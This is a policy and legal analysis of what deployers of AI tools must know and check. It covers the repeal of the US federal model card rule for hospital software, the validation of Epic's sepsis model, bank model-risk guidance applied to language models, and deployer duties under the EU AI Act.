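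For other deployers, the firm's duty is probably the more important of the two. Suppose an insurer tells its claims handlers to compare every AI summary with the full file, which takes 15 minutes, and gives each handler 40 files a day. The checking alone would take ten hours, so the handlers will skip some of it. Each handler also sees too few errors to work out how often the summaries are wrong, but the insurer can collect errors from all of them. If a customer loses money because of a bad summary, the insurer cannot reasonably blame the handler who approved it. The insurer chose the tool and set the workload, and only the insurer could have found out how much checking the summaries needed.

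## Hospitals and the federal model card rule, 2024 to 2026

Before switching on a patient warning system, a hospital needs to know how often the system misses patients, because nurses can examine the patients it flags but have no prompt to re-examine the ones it misses. Since January 2025, a federal rule has required American makers of hospital record software to give their customers this kind of information. Most of the tools the rule covers do one narrow job, such as predicting a disease, but it also covers language models that help staff make decisions about care. The government has repealed the requirement, effective 28 December 2026.

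### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients are more likely to survive if doctors treat it early. Epic Systems, the largest American supplier of hospital record software, offered customers a model that scored each inpatient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals used it. Epic had built it using data from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems, and outsiders knew little about how well it worked elsewhere.

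Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on patients from outside Epic's own data. They studied the records of 27,697 patients who had 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of the stays, or about 7%.

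A common measure of such a model is the chance that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. Guessing would achieve 50%. Epic reported between 76% and 83%, but Wong and colleagues found 63%. With the alert threshold set within Epic's recommended range, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%. It flagged 6,971 stays, of which only 843 involved sepsis, so doctors would have had to assess about eight patients to find one with sepsis. Only 183 of those 843 stays involved patients who had not received antibiotics promptly, the group an alert was most likely to help.

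Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model to the hospital, which it said customers must do before use. In October 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic was overhauling the model. The company changed the model's input data and its definition of when sepsis begins, and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients' records before using it. The 2021 figures therefore apply to an old version and are a poor guide to what Epic sells today.

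A hospital could have discovered the problem by testing the model on its own old records, without a research department. If it admits 10,000 patients a year and 7% of them develop sepsis, one month of records would contain about 58 cases. If the model would have flagged only 19 of those in time, it probably catches between 22% and 46% of all cases, which is far too few for staff to assume that a patient without an alert doesn't have sepsis. A doctor would need a few days to read the charts and decide who really had sepsis.

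### What the rule required

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US Department of Health and Human Services, runs a programme that certifies record software. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals rely on certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. According to the California Department of Justice (2026), nearly all acute care hospitals outside the federal government use certified software.

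ONC (2024) published the rule known as HTI-1 on 9 January 2024. It took effect on 11 March, according to a timetable from ONC (2024), but software companies had until 31 December to supply the new information. For each predictive tool that came with their software, such as a sepsis alert, they had to provide 31 facts called source attributes. Many people called the result a model card. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) and Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a post on a health care blog, describe what the attributes contained:

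- who developed the tool, who paid for it and when it was last revised;
- what it produces, which patients and uses it is intended for, and which uses are out of scope;
- its known risks and limits;
- the data used to train and test it, and whether it uses facts such as race, age or social circumstances;
- how the developer validated it and how well it performed;
- how the developer would maintain and monitor it.

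The information had to be in plain language, and users could reach it through a display, a menu or a link. The regulation required access only for a limited set of identified users, so a hospital could show the information to the people who choose its software without showing it to every nurse. If a hospital had built a tool itself or bought it from another company, the record software had to have a place to enter the same facts. Software companies also had to manage the risks of the tools they supplied.

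HTI-1 required disclosure but did not set a minimum accuracy. A company whose model had never been externally validated could state that this information was unavailable. Even that answer would have been useful to a hospital considering Epic's sepsis model, because the hospital would have learned that the only accuracy figures came from the seller.

### The government's reasons for repeal

In December 2025 the agency, then calling itself ASTP/ONC, proposed removing the source attributes and the risk management requirement. Its proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025), first points to a change of policy. HTI-1 had cited two of President Biden's executive orders, one on racial equity and one on AI. President Trump had revoked both and ordered agencies to reconsider actions taken under the AI order. The agency admitted that it had first proposed the source attributes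 more than six months before Biden's AI order, but said that its aims had been much the same as the order's.

The agency also gave practical reasons. Software companies had reported that most clinical users lacked the time or technical background to use the information. The agency said it had no publicly available evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed a source attribute. It also had no such evidence that the requirement had led a hospital to drop a bad algorithm or test one on its own patients. It concluded that it had been wrong to assume hospitals would find the information valuable when deciding whether to use a tool.

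In 2024 the agency estimated that better information would lead hospitals to choose more accurate sepsis models and save up to $3 billion over ten years. By December 2025 it had found no published research showing that the source attributes had improved how hospitals chose or used AI. It also said that the rule's burden discouraged innovation and that the rule was unfair to makers of certified software, because companies selling similar tools without certification did not have to comply.

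ONC published the final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), known as HTI-5, on 28 October 2026. Most of it takes effect on 28 December, according to GAO's report to Congress on the rule, *Department of Health and Human Services*. ONC had proposed to abolish 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, but it abolished only 14 and revised seven (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). It did remove the source attributes, as proposed. Software companies will also no longer have to review their risk management or keep the attributes up to date for certification (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*).

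According to Nonalgorithmic, a large majority of the public comments on the source attributes opposed removing them. Some commenters argued that the attributes were meant for a hospital's governance, purchasing and safety teams. The agency agreed that transparency was valuable, but replied that clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal rule against discrimination in health care.

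The first of these answers does not address the commenters' point about purchasing teams, since a committee can use a document that no doctor opens. The last is only partly right. Nonalgorithmic notes that many decision tools inside record software fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices, which leaves only the discrimination rule to cover them. That rule would not cover a sepsis model that missed two-thirds of cases in every racial group, because the model would be dangerous but not discriminatory.

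The government's cost argument is hard to assess because the savings it expects from HTI-5, $1.55 billion or about $108 million a year, cover all the changes to certification and do not separate out the cost of the source attributes. The companies' complaint about unequal treatment is stronger. A hospital can buy a sepsis tool from an uncertified company and receive none of the 31 facts, although the tool may be just as dangerous. That inequality could justify extending the requirement as easily as abolishing it, but the agency said its legal powers did not cover the other companies.

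### California's inquiry and the intended readers

In August 2022 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, began an inquiry into how hospitals deal with racial bias in the decision tools they buy. His February 2026 letter opposing the repeal describes three problems that many of the hospitals reported. They relied on the supplier's own assessment that a tool was ethical and unbiased. They generally knew little about how the supplier had built it, often because the supplier treated the information as secret. Some had removed race from the data without checking whether the tool was still biased.

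The first two problems closely resemble those South Wales Police had with its face recognition supplier. The letter does not say how many hospitals answered or what share reported each problem. The inquiry also began more than two years before hospitals received the source attributes. The inquiry is therefore good evidence that hospitals lacked information, but it only weakly supports the claim that they used the information once they had it.

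Bonta also cited the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. The coalition surveyed its members in March 2025, and about 90% of the more than 150 respondents rated transparency about AI as important. People who join such a group probably care more about the subject than most hospital managers do, and some of them work for technology companies. Respondents may also consider transparency important without reading model cards.

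The coalition's own model card is better evidence of demand. It is a voluntary form on which a developer describes a tool's uses, limits and test results, with fields similar to the source attributes. According to the California Department of Justice, 36 health systems, including Kaiser Permanente, have adopted it in practice. They were willing to spend time on model cards although the law did not require it. But these are mostly large organisations with specialist staff, so their adoption is weak evidence of demand at small rural hospitals.

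The strongest argument against the repeal is that the attributes were intended for organisations. AHIMA's *ONC Decision Support Interventions Certification Criteria*, a guide from the association of health information professionals, says they were meant to help organisations judge whether a tool was fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe. A hospital makes that judgment mainly when it chooses a tool and when it reviews how the tool is working. Doctors cannot stop to study the training data while treating a patient, and hospitals should not rely on them to do so.

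The proposal mentioned administrators in its remark about a single user. But it said nobody would use the information because clinicians lack the time and technical background. A purchasing committee can set aside an afternoon to review the information and ask a statistician to attend.

Sometimes a committee could question a tool without the statistician's help. Bonta's letter describes a 2019 study in *Science* of a tool that hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra care. The tool predicted each patient's future costs and treated them as a measure of need. Because Black patients had less access to care, less money was spent on them, so the tool underestimated how ill they were. If a card had stated that the tool predicted cost, an administrator with no technical training would have had reason to ask whether cost was a good measure of illness.

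### Missing evidence and evidence of non-use

In the proposal, the agency said it had seen no public evidence that anyone had read the source attributes. This does not show that nobody had, because people would normally have read them inside a hospital's private software, and a committee that rejected a tool would have had little reason to announce it.

Suppose, with invented figures, that hospital committees were equally likely beforehand to be using the attributes widely or ignoring them, and that widespread use had only a 10% chance of producing public evidence in the first year. Finding none would reduce the probability of widespread use from 50% to about 47%, so the agency should hardly have changed its mind. If the chance of public evidence were 90% instead, finding none would reduce the probability to about 9%. The argument therefore depends on how visible widespread use would have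 been, which the agency does not discuss in its proposal.

Software with the new information first reached hospitals at the beginning of 2025 and the proposal appeared that December, so researchers would also have had less than a year to observe any effects, collect data and publish. The agency had expected the savings from better sepsis models to come over ten years.

The claim that clinicians lacked time came from an April 2025 letter by the EHR Association, which represents the record software companies. It sent the letter less than four months after the deadline. The association's members were well placed to know what their customers did, but they also had to pay for compliance. When the final rule appeared, the EHR Association (2026) said it was pleased that the agency had adopted a number of its recommendations.

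Those companies could probably have supplied counts of how often people opened the source attributes, which would have been more informative than a search for public evidence. Elsewhere in the proposal, the agency used similar figures from them to show that doctors were using a function that compares a patient's records from different places. Epic's customers had used it to reconcile 66 million medications, 7 million allergies and 40 million medical problems. Oracle's customers had accepted about 491,000 medications from outside records each month and rejected 2.69 million.

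The counts would have needed to separate administrators from clinicians and compare the number of tools reviewed with the number a hospital owned. Suppose a hospital has 40 predictive tools that produce 200,000 alerts a year, and its safety committee opens each tool's attributes three times. Those 120 views equal 0.06% of the alerts, which would suggest that almost nobody was interested even though the committee had reviewed every tool.

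Even an accurate count would not show whether reading the information had helped. To find out, the agency could have asked hospitals whether they had rejected a tool, changed an alert setting or run a test because of something they read. It could also have checked whether companies had filled in the attributes usefully. If hospitals opened the cards once, found only vague statements and never returned, the right response might have been to demand better answers from the companies. Bonta similarly said that difficulties in using the cards were a reason to revise the requirement.

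The repeal might still have been right. The agency would have had a strong case if it had collected the data and found that committees ignored the information. But nobody outside the software companies and the hospitals could tell from the evidence published by the agency and its critics whether hospitals were using it. Studies of model documentation in other industries help to answer the broader question of whether deployers read it.

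### How many hospitals test their tools

The evidence on whether hospitals validate models locally is better. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong et al., 2025) analyses answers from 2,425 hospitals to the American Hospital Association's 2023 technology survey. About 65% used predictive models, and 79% of those had models from the company that supplies their health record software. Of the hospitals that used models, 61% said they had tested them for accuracy on their own data, but only 44% said they had tested them for bias.

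Hospitals were more likely to test models if they had high profit margins, belonged to a larger system or built their own. The hospitals that tested least therefore most needed the supplier's figures, but they may also have had the fewest people able to interpret them.

In ONC's analysis of the 2024 survey, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI. Roughly four-fifths of those hospitals said they had evaluated it for accuracy, and about three-quarters said they had evaluated it for bias. The improvement may be partly real, but the hospitals were reporting on themselves, and a hospital that had tested only one of its 40 tools may have said that it tests its AI. The survey also does not show whether the tests were good.

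Both surveys cover the period before hospitals had the source attributes, so they cannot show whether the requirement encouraged testing. The agency could have compared them with answers for 2025 and 2026, but it decided on the repeal without measuring what had changed.

In a negligence case, a claimant could use the surveys to argue that local testing is now normal practice and that a hospital that did none fell below that standard. The argument is stronger for accuracy testing than for bias testing, and stronger against a large hospital than a small one. A hospital that had not tested could have pointed to many others like it in 2023, but to far fewer by 2024.

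### What the repeal changes in a negligence case

As long as the source attributes are in a hospital's software, the hospital can open them with almost no effort. Under the doctrine of constructive knowledge, a court could easily treat the hospital as knowing their contents, even if no administrator had looked. If the attributes showed that nobody had validated a sepsis model on outside patients, the hospital could not plausibly claim that this was hidden from it.

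After 28 December a hospital may have to ask the supplier for the same information. That is harder, but writing a letter is a very small burden compared with the harm from missed sepsis. Rite Aid had no federal model card for its face recognition software, and the Federal Trade Commission still criticised it for not asking whether anyone had tested the software. After the repeal, hospitals can still use the information they have already read, and they would be wise to save the attributes of their current tools in case the supplier removes those attributes in an update.

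A hospital's lawyers could strengthen its defence by quoting the agency's conclusion that the information had not proved valuable to hospitals choosing a tool. A court need not give that conclusion much weight, because the agency was deciding what software companies must do to earn a certificate, not whether a hospital acts reasonably if it knows nothing about a tool. The agency also had no data on how hospitals used the information.

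American courts have long looked beyond regulations when deciding what care a hospital owes. In *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), a college football player lost his leg after a doctor put it in a cast that was too tight and nurses failed to act on the signs of poor circulation. The Supreme Court of Illinois upheld a verdict against the hospital. It held that the jury could consider state regulations, the hospital's own rules and the standards of a private accreditation body, though none was conclusive.

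The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025. The two organisations ask hospitals to assess the risks and biases of AI tools and to monitor their quality after installation. The guidance is voluntary, but courts consider many voluntary standards. After the repeal, a patient's lawyer could use the guidance much as they could have used the federal rule.

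Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination by health care providers that receive federal money. Its regulations also still require them to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their decision tools use factors such as race, sex, age or disability. The source attributes listed several of these factors, and Bonta warned in his letter that hospitals would find it much harder to comply without the attributes.

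### What a hospital must now obtain by contract

Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase agreements and to require them again whenever the supplier updates the model. A hospital that only copies the old list into a contract could receive answers too vague to use, so it should also ask for enough detail to check them. For a sepsis model, it needs to know how the developer defined sepsis, how early the alert came, and how many cases the model caught and missed at the alert setting the hospital will use.

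This is harder with a general-purpose model, because a company may describe its accuracy in terms that sound precise but are impossible to interpret. In 2024 the Texas Attorney General settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals a generative AI product that summarised patients' records. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The Attorney General alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing but agreed to explain what such figures mean and how it calculates them.

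A hospital could hardly check that claim itself. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one summary in 100,000 contains a severe error, its staff would have to read about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. They would also have to agree on what counts as severe. The hospital therefore needs the supplier to disclose how many summaries it examined, who examined them and what they treated as an error. If the supplier had checked 3,000 summaries and found no severe errors, it could claim with the same confidence only that the rate is below about one in 1,000, which is 100 times the advertised rate.

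Beyond the supplier's own figures, the contract should give the hospital what it needs to test and monitor the tool:

- permission to run the tool on past patients' records before it affects anyone's care, and access to the results;
- the name of any general-purpose model inside the product, and notice before the supplier replaces it or changes its instructions;
- prompt warning of faults that the supplier or other hospitals discover;
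- records of the tool's outputs, in a form that the hospital can compare with what later happened to the patients;
- permission to share test results with other hospitals.

The permission to test is probably the most valuable of these, because no supplier can know how a tool will perform on a particular hospital's patients. With it, a hospital can also look for problems that documentation seldom reveals. Bonta's letter cites a 2025 study from the hospital group Cedars-Sinai in which two language models left out medication for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder when the patient's race was stated, but recommended it when race was omitted. Newer models may behave differently, and a hospital can check its own tool by running the same cases with only the patient's race changed.

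A rural hospital with one supplier may have to accept the standard contract, but it can still ask the supplier to complete the Coalition for Health AI's model card. This takes the supplier little work if it has already completed the card for larger customers. A contract that makes the supplier pay for faults is worth having, but the hospital still has its own duties to patients, some of which it may be unable to delegate.

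The hospital must also keep records after the tool goes live, because from 28 December certification will no longer require software companies to manage the risks of their predictive tools. In a Medicare pilot of AI for approving treatment, the AI approved 62% of requests in Texas, but 84% were approved after clinicians reviewed them, according to Nonalgorithmic, which cites documents that the Electronic Frontier Foundation obtained through a lawsuit. The clinicians therefore reversed about 58% of the cases that the AI did not approve. A hospital that recorded only the final decisions would know that 84% of requests were approved, but not how often its staff corrected the AI.

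## Banks that use models built by others

Bank supervisors wrote the most detailed official American account of what an organisation should understand about a model it did not build. They wrote it in 2011 for models that forecast loan losses or price securities. In April 2026 they replaced it with looser guidance that leaves out generative AI, but a bank can still apply most of the 2011 method to a language model.

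### Validation under the 2011 guidance

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* in 2011. Bankers usually call it SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's letter. The FDIC, the third federal banking agency, adopted the guidance in 2017 but generally did not apply it to banks with less than $1 billion in assets.

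The agencies warned that a model can be wrong, and that a bank can misuse a sound model by applying it to a purpose it does not suit. A buyer of a general-purpose model has particular reason to worry about misuse, because the provider did not build the model for the buyer's task.

For a model that estimates each borrower's chance of default, the bank's reviewers had to start with its conceptual soundness, examining the theory behind the model, its variables and its data. They read the developers' evidence for these choices and ran their own tests. In a sensitivity analysis, for example, they changed an input slightly to see whether the output moved by a plausible amount. A halving of a borrower's predicted risk after adding $100 to annual income would have indicated a problem.

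The bank also had to compare the model's predictions with actual outcomes from a period that the developers had not used to build it. If the model predicted that 200 of 10,000 borrowers would default and 320 did, the bank would have to find out whether the model had left out something important or a recession had made it out of date.

The bank monitored the model for as long as it was in use. It compared the model with alternatives, reviewed it at least once a year and validated any material change. It also had to record when staff overruled the model and whether they had been right to. If overruling the model consistently improved the results, the agencies took this as a sign that the model needed rebuilding.

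The agencies wanted "effective challenge" from people who had no stake in the model's approval, knew enough to criticise it and had the standing to get it changed. A skilled statistician is little use as a reviewer if her manager's bonus depends on the launch, or if nobody has to act on her report. The agencies suggested looking for cases where a bank had changed a model because of a validation.

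### Suppliers that withhold details

Banks had to apply the same principles to models they bought. They were to require the supplier to explain the model's design and intended use, provide test results, and state the model's limits. The agencies also expected each bank to validate its own use of the model rather than rely only on the supplier's information.

The agencies accepted that a supplier might not show a bank its code. In that case the bank might have to rely more on sensitivity analysis and on comparison with other models, neither of which requires access to the model's workings. The bank also had to use its own results to monitor the model.

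If a bank could not do the necessary validation before using a model, it had to record this, tell senior managers and users, and add other controls to make up for the uncertainty. Until the bank had resolved any significant faults found in validation, it could use the model only under tight constraints or not at all. Banks also had to keep as much knowledge of the model in-house as possible and plan for losing it, for example if the supplier went out of business.

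A small bank did not need its own model builders, but it still had to make sure that a model it bought suited its business. This division of work also makes sense for other small deployers.

### The 2026 revision

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026). The new guidance keeps effective challenge and the three parts of validation, but drops the annual review and lets a bank use a model before validating it if the business need is urgent. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They state that ignoring it "will not result in supervisory criticism", although they may still act against unsafe practices that result from poor model management.

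The section on suppliers is shorter as well. The agencies still consider it sound practice for a bank to understand the design, data and performance of a model it buys and to monitor the model's results. They no longer list what a bank should demand from the supplier, and they have dropped the expectation that it plan for losing the model. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell calls the new expectations "streamlined". According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the principles still apply if a bank cannot get the information it asks for.

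A footnote in the revised guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves each bank to decide what controls they need. The earlier guidance didn't fit language models well either, because its 2011 definition of a model covered only methods that produce numbers. But the agencies did at least say then that banks should subject other methods to "a rigorous control process". Six months before the revision, CBA (2025), a bank trade group, argued that the old principles should apply to AI from outside suppliers, and complained that supervisors interpreted them inconsistently.

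The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) said the agencies would soon request information about banks' use of AI. The request was still planned in July, according to the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

On 4 November, the OCC (2026) partly filled the gap with a framework for its examiners. It covers generative and agentic AI, which the OCC now calls "Super Intelligence", following an executive order. The OCC suggests that controls could depend on the consequences of failure rather than on how advanced the technology is. A simple program that can start payments may therefore need more control than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafting. Morrison Foerster explains in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) that the framework creates no requirements for banks, but shows what examiners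 may consider. A bank may, for example, adapt its validation to models that an outside company continuously updates, and reassess a use after a material change.

Banks therefore have no binding list of checks for a language model, but they must answer examiners' questions about it. The OCC and the Federal Reserve now ask about AI governance, suppliers and kill switches in routine examinations, as Tolomia (2026) reports in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus*. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, and in September their umbrella group published a list of questions and documents that state examiners may use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*).

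British supervisors define a model more broadly. The Prudential Regulation Authority's principles, which took effect in May 2024, cover models whose output is not a number, so they can apply to a language model. The principles are aimed at banks with permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. These banks should satisfy themselves that a supplier's model has been validated to their own standards. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks to have exit plans for technology suppliers that support critical or important functions.

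### The guidance as evidence of reasonable care

A customer suing an American bank could cite SR 11-7 even though the agencies have withdrawn it. It shows that a method for checking other companies' models has existed since 2011, and the agencies said at the time that many of its steps were already common practice. The new guidance leaves out generative AI, but that would be a weak defence for the bank. The agencies' stated reason was that the technology was changing quickly, not that it was safe, and they told banks to work out suitable controls themselves. A bank that has validated its credit models for fifteen years would find it especially hard to explain why it had not tested a language model at all.

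But supervisors wrote the guidance mainly to protect banks. In the 2026 version, model risk means the potential for "adverse financial consequences", and a bank can judge a model's importance partly by the size of the portfolio it affects. A model that wrongly turns away a few hundred customers with small claims might rank very low on that measure. A court in a negligence case would also count the customers' losses.

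### Drafting replies to complaints

According to PYMNTS's *OCC Recommends Banks Sharpen AI Defense Tactics*, banks' early uses of generative AI focus on productivity and customer service. Suppose a bank receives 5,000 complaints a month and wants a general-purpose model to draft the replies, with an employee editing and approving each one. Because the letters go to customers, this resembles the OCC's example of internal drafting only if the employee really reads each draft.

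The bank cannot assess the model's conceptual soundness as it would a credit model's. The provider does not disclose the training data or the weights, the numbers inside the model that determine its output. The bank therefore cannot tell whether the training data included many banking complaints, or another bank's refund rules that the model might present as this bank's. Even with the weights, the bank's statisticians could not work out why the model produced a particular sentence, whereas they could explain the result of a simple credit risk formula.

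The bank can examine everything it adds to the model, such as instructions, policies and the customer records the model can access. It should write down why it chose them, much as the agencies expected banks to justify how they customised a supplier's product. Some errors that seem to come from the model will turn out to come from an outdated policy document.

The most useful test uses the bank's own closed complaints, because published examples may have been in the model's training data. The bank picks 600 at random and has the model draft a reply to each. Two experienced complaint handlers who did not work on the project then compare each draft with the customer's file. They should not treat the letter the bank originally sent as the right answer, since it may have been wrong. If they find serious errors in 24 drafts, or 4%, the true rate is probably between 2.7% and 5.9%.

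To interpret that figure, the bank needs a comparison. It could mix in letters written by staff and drafts from a second model, without telling the handlers which is which. If staff make serious errors in 5% of letters, the model may be an improvement.

For the sensitivity analysis, the bank can rewrite the same complaint with spelling mistakes, in an angrier tone or under a different name. It should also run each version several times, because a language model can produce different drafts from identical input. If the drafts offer a refund in reply to the polite version but not the angry one, the bank has found a serious fault without seeing inside the model.

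Someone outside the complaints department should review all this and have the power to stop the launch. In 2011 the agencies warned that people who use a model are less likely to question results that benefit them. A department with a budget for compensation, for example, may not object to a model that rejects too many complaints.

The bank also has to test how well its employees check the drafts. It could plant errors in 50 drafts, count how many the employees notice, and intercept the rest before they reach customers. If they catch 35, or 70%, and catch the model's own errors at the same rate, 1.2% of letters, about 60 a month, will still go out with a serious error. How often employees edit the drafts is less informative, because a low rate could mean that the drafts are good or that nobody is reading them.

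Sixty bad letters a month may be too many, but the bank can reduce the number without knowing why the model makes mistakes. If most of the errors concern deadlines, the bank can insert the dates from its own database. It can also avoid using the model for complaints about fraud, where a wrong answer may cost a customer their savings.

After launch, repeat complaints will reveal some of the remaining errors, but a customer who wrongly believes they have no claim may never write again. So the bank needs to check a random sample of sent letters against the files every month.

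### When the provider updates the model

The bank validated one version of the model. Providers often let business customers choose a fixed version, but they retire old versions after a while. If the bank gets the model through a software vendor, the vendor may also switch models on its own schedule. SR 11-7 called for validation after a material change and for testing the old and new versions against the same outcomes. If the bank has kept its 600 test complaints, it can run both versions on them before it switches.

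Suppose the new version makes serious errors in 18 drafts, down from 24. It could have corrected 18 of the old errors and made 12 new ones. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still occur by chance about 36% of the time, so the test does not show that the new version is better. The 12 new errors also need review, because if nine of them misstate how a customer can appeal, employees who have learned to check deadlines in the old model's drafts may miss them.

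If a full validation takes eight weeks and the provider replaces the model twice a year, repeating the whole validation each time would take the bank nearly a third of the year. The bank can instead keep the work that the update does not affect, such as the review of its policy documents, and repeat the tests on the old complaints, the rewritten versions and the planted errors. If it relied on an annual review alone, it would spend months depending on tests of a model it no longer uses.

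A supplier may change the model without notice. The bank can check for this by running the same 200 complaints every week and grading the drafts, which would take about ten hours at three minutes each. If the model normally makes serious errors in about eight drafts and one week makes them in 20, chance is unlikely to explain the increase. A small change would be harder to detect, and the bank would still have sent a week's letters before it noticed a large one. It should therefore ask for advance notice in the contract. If the bank receives notice and switches without testing, it would find it hard to argue in court that it could not have known the model had changed.

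The agencies have dropped the requirement to plan for losing a model, but such a plan is also useful here. If the new version fails the tests and the provider is about to retire the old one, the bank needs a second model it has already tested, or enough trained staff to write the letters. At 20 minutes each, 5,000 letters a month take about 1,667 hours, or roughly 11 full-time employees. A bank that has moved those employees to other work may have to choose between using a model that failed its tests and leaving customers without an answer.

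## The EU AI Act and Colorado's statute: duties of deployers in legislation

The European Union and Colorado wrote duties for deployers into statute, whereas American banks have no binding list of checks for a language model. The EU's AI Act requires deployers of some systems to follow the provider's instructions. Colorado passed an act in 2024 that would have required them to take reasonable care, but replaced it before it took effect.

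The AI Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, the finished product that somebody uses. Under the Act's definitions, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an organisation that puts a system on the market or into service under its own name can be a provider even if another firm developed the system for it. An insurer that built a claims assistant on OpenAI's model, as Travelers did in the United States, would therefore be both provider and deployer of the assistant under EU law. An employer that bought a finished hiring tool would normally be only a deployer.

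Most of the Act's duties for deployers concern high-risk systems. Some of these are parts of regulated products, such as medical devices. Others serve purposes listed in Annex III, which include education, employment, access to essential services and border control, according to a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox. Annex III does not list an airline's refund chatbot.

### From the model's provider to the deployer

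Suppose a software company builds a hiring tool on a general-purpose model and sells it to a supermarket chain. *Article 53*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires the model's provider to give firms like the software company enough information to have "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and to meet their own duties under the Act. The provider can still protect its trade secrets.

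The European Commission's *Annex XII* requires the provider to describe, at a minimum, the model's intended tasks, the kinds of system it can go into, the acceptable use policy, the architecture and number of parameters, the input and output formats, and the data used for training and testing. The list doesn't mention test results or known faults. The software company could receive every item without learning how often the model misreads a CV, and would have to rely on the broader requirement about capabilities and limitations to ask for more.

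The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025, includes a Model Documentation Form for recording these facts. The form marks which answers are for regulators and which are for firms building on the model. Providers that sign the code promise to answer requests from these firms within 14 days, except in unusual circumstances, but a firm that never asks may receive very little. Providers also promise to supply further information if a firm needs it to understand the model's limits.

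The software company must then write instructions for use for the supermarket. These are closer to what a deployer needs. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires them to state:

- the tool's intended purpose;
- the accuracy the provider measured and the deployer can expect, and what might reduce it;
- known or foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including those from reasonably foreseeable misuse;
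- where appropriate, how well the tool works for particular groups of people;
- how people should oversee the tool and interpret its output.

Finally, the supermarket must use the tool according to its instructions. The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires it to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, make sure any input data it controls is relevant and representative, monitor the tool, and keep its logs for at least six months. The supermarket must tell its workers and the job applicants that it is using the tool.

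If the supermarket has reason to think that the tool may be dangerous even when used as directed, it must stop using the tool and inform the provider and the authorities. But Article 26 doesn't require it to test the tool on its own past applications before launch. A supermarket that did no local validation could comply with the article and still be careless by the standard of the 2011 American bank guidance.

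Some deployers don't expect to have any duties. A consultant writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists the belief that compliance is "the vendor's job" among deployers' common mistakes.

### Organisations that receive only the finished system

The supermarket has no right under Article 53 to see what the model's provider told the software company. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) treats firms that integrate a model and firms that deploy the result as separate groups, and the Annex XII information is for the integrators. The supermarket depends on the software company to turn that information into instructions. If the model's provider warned that the model reads scanned documents badly and the software company left this out of the instructions, the supermarket might never find out, even though many of its applicants send scanned CVs.

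A deployer of an ordinary customer service chatbot is entitled to less information, because Article 13 requires instructions for use only for high-risk systems. The Act does require the model's provider to publish a summary of the content used in training, but Air Canada could not have learned from such a summary that its chatbot might misstate the refund policy.

Longer supply chains lose more information. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) describes high-risk tools built on a system such as Microsoft's Copilot, which uses a model from OpenAI. The firm in the middle may not have full information about the model. An AI agent used in hiring may also call on a search engine, and the search company does not know that it is contributing to a hiring decision.

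The Act addresses part of this problem by requiring the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the suppliers will give. The supermarket isn't a party to that agreement. Schnurr warns that suppliers may refuse to serve high-risk uses if they consider the duty to share information uncertain or excessive, and that this could deprive people of useful medical tools. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which supported the series his paper appeared in, have an interest in a narrow duty, but a small model company might well refuse for the reason he gives.

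In a negligence case, this gap, like a supplier's secrecy, would only partly excuse the deployer, because the deployer can still ask the software company for the model's documentation, read the model's public system card and test the tool.

### When a deployer becomes a provider

A deployer can take on a provider's much heavier duties without building anything. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, the supermarket would become the provider if it put its own name on a high-risk tool (although a contract can allocate the duties differently), substantially modified such a tool, or changed a system's purpose in a way that made it high-risk.

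The last of these matters most for general-purpose models. If the supermarket's recruiters asked an office chatbot to rank CVs, they would be using an ordinary system for an Annex III purpose. Schnurr thinks this would probably turn the supermarket from a deployer into a provider. It would then need a risk management system, technical documentation and a formal assessment that the chatbot complies with the Act, which it could hardly complete for a product it doesn't control.

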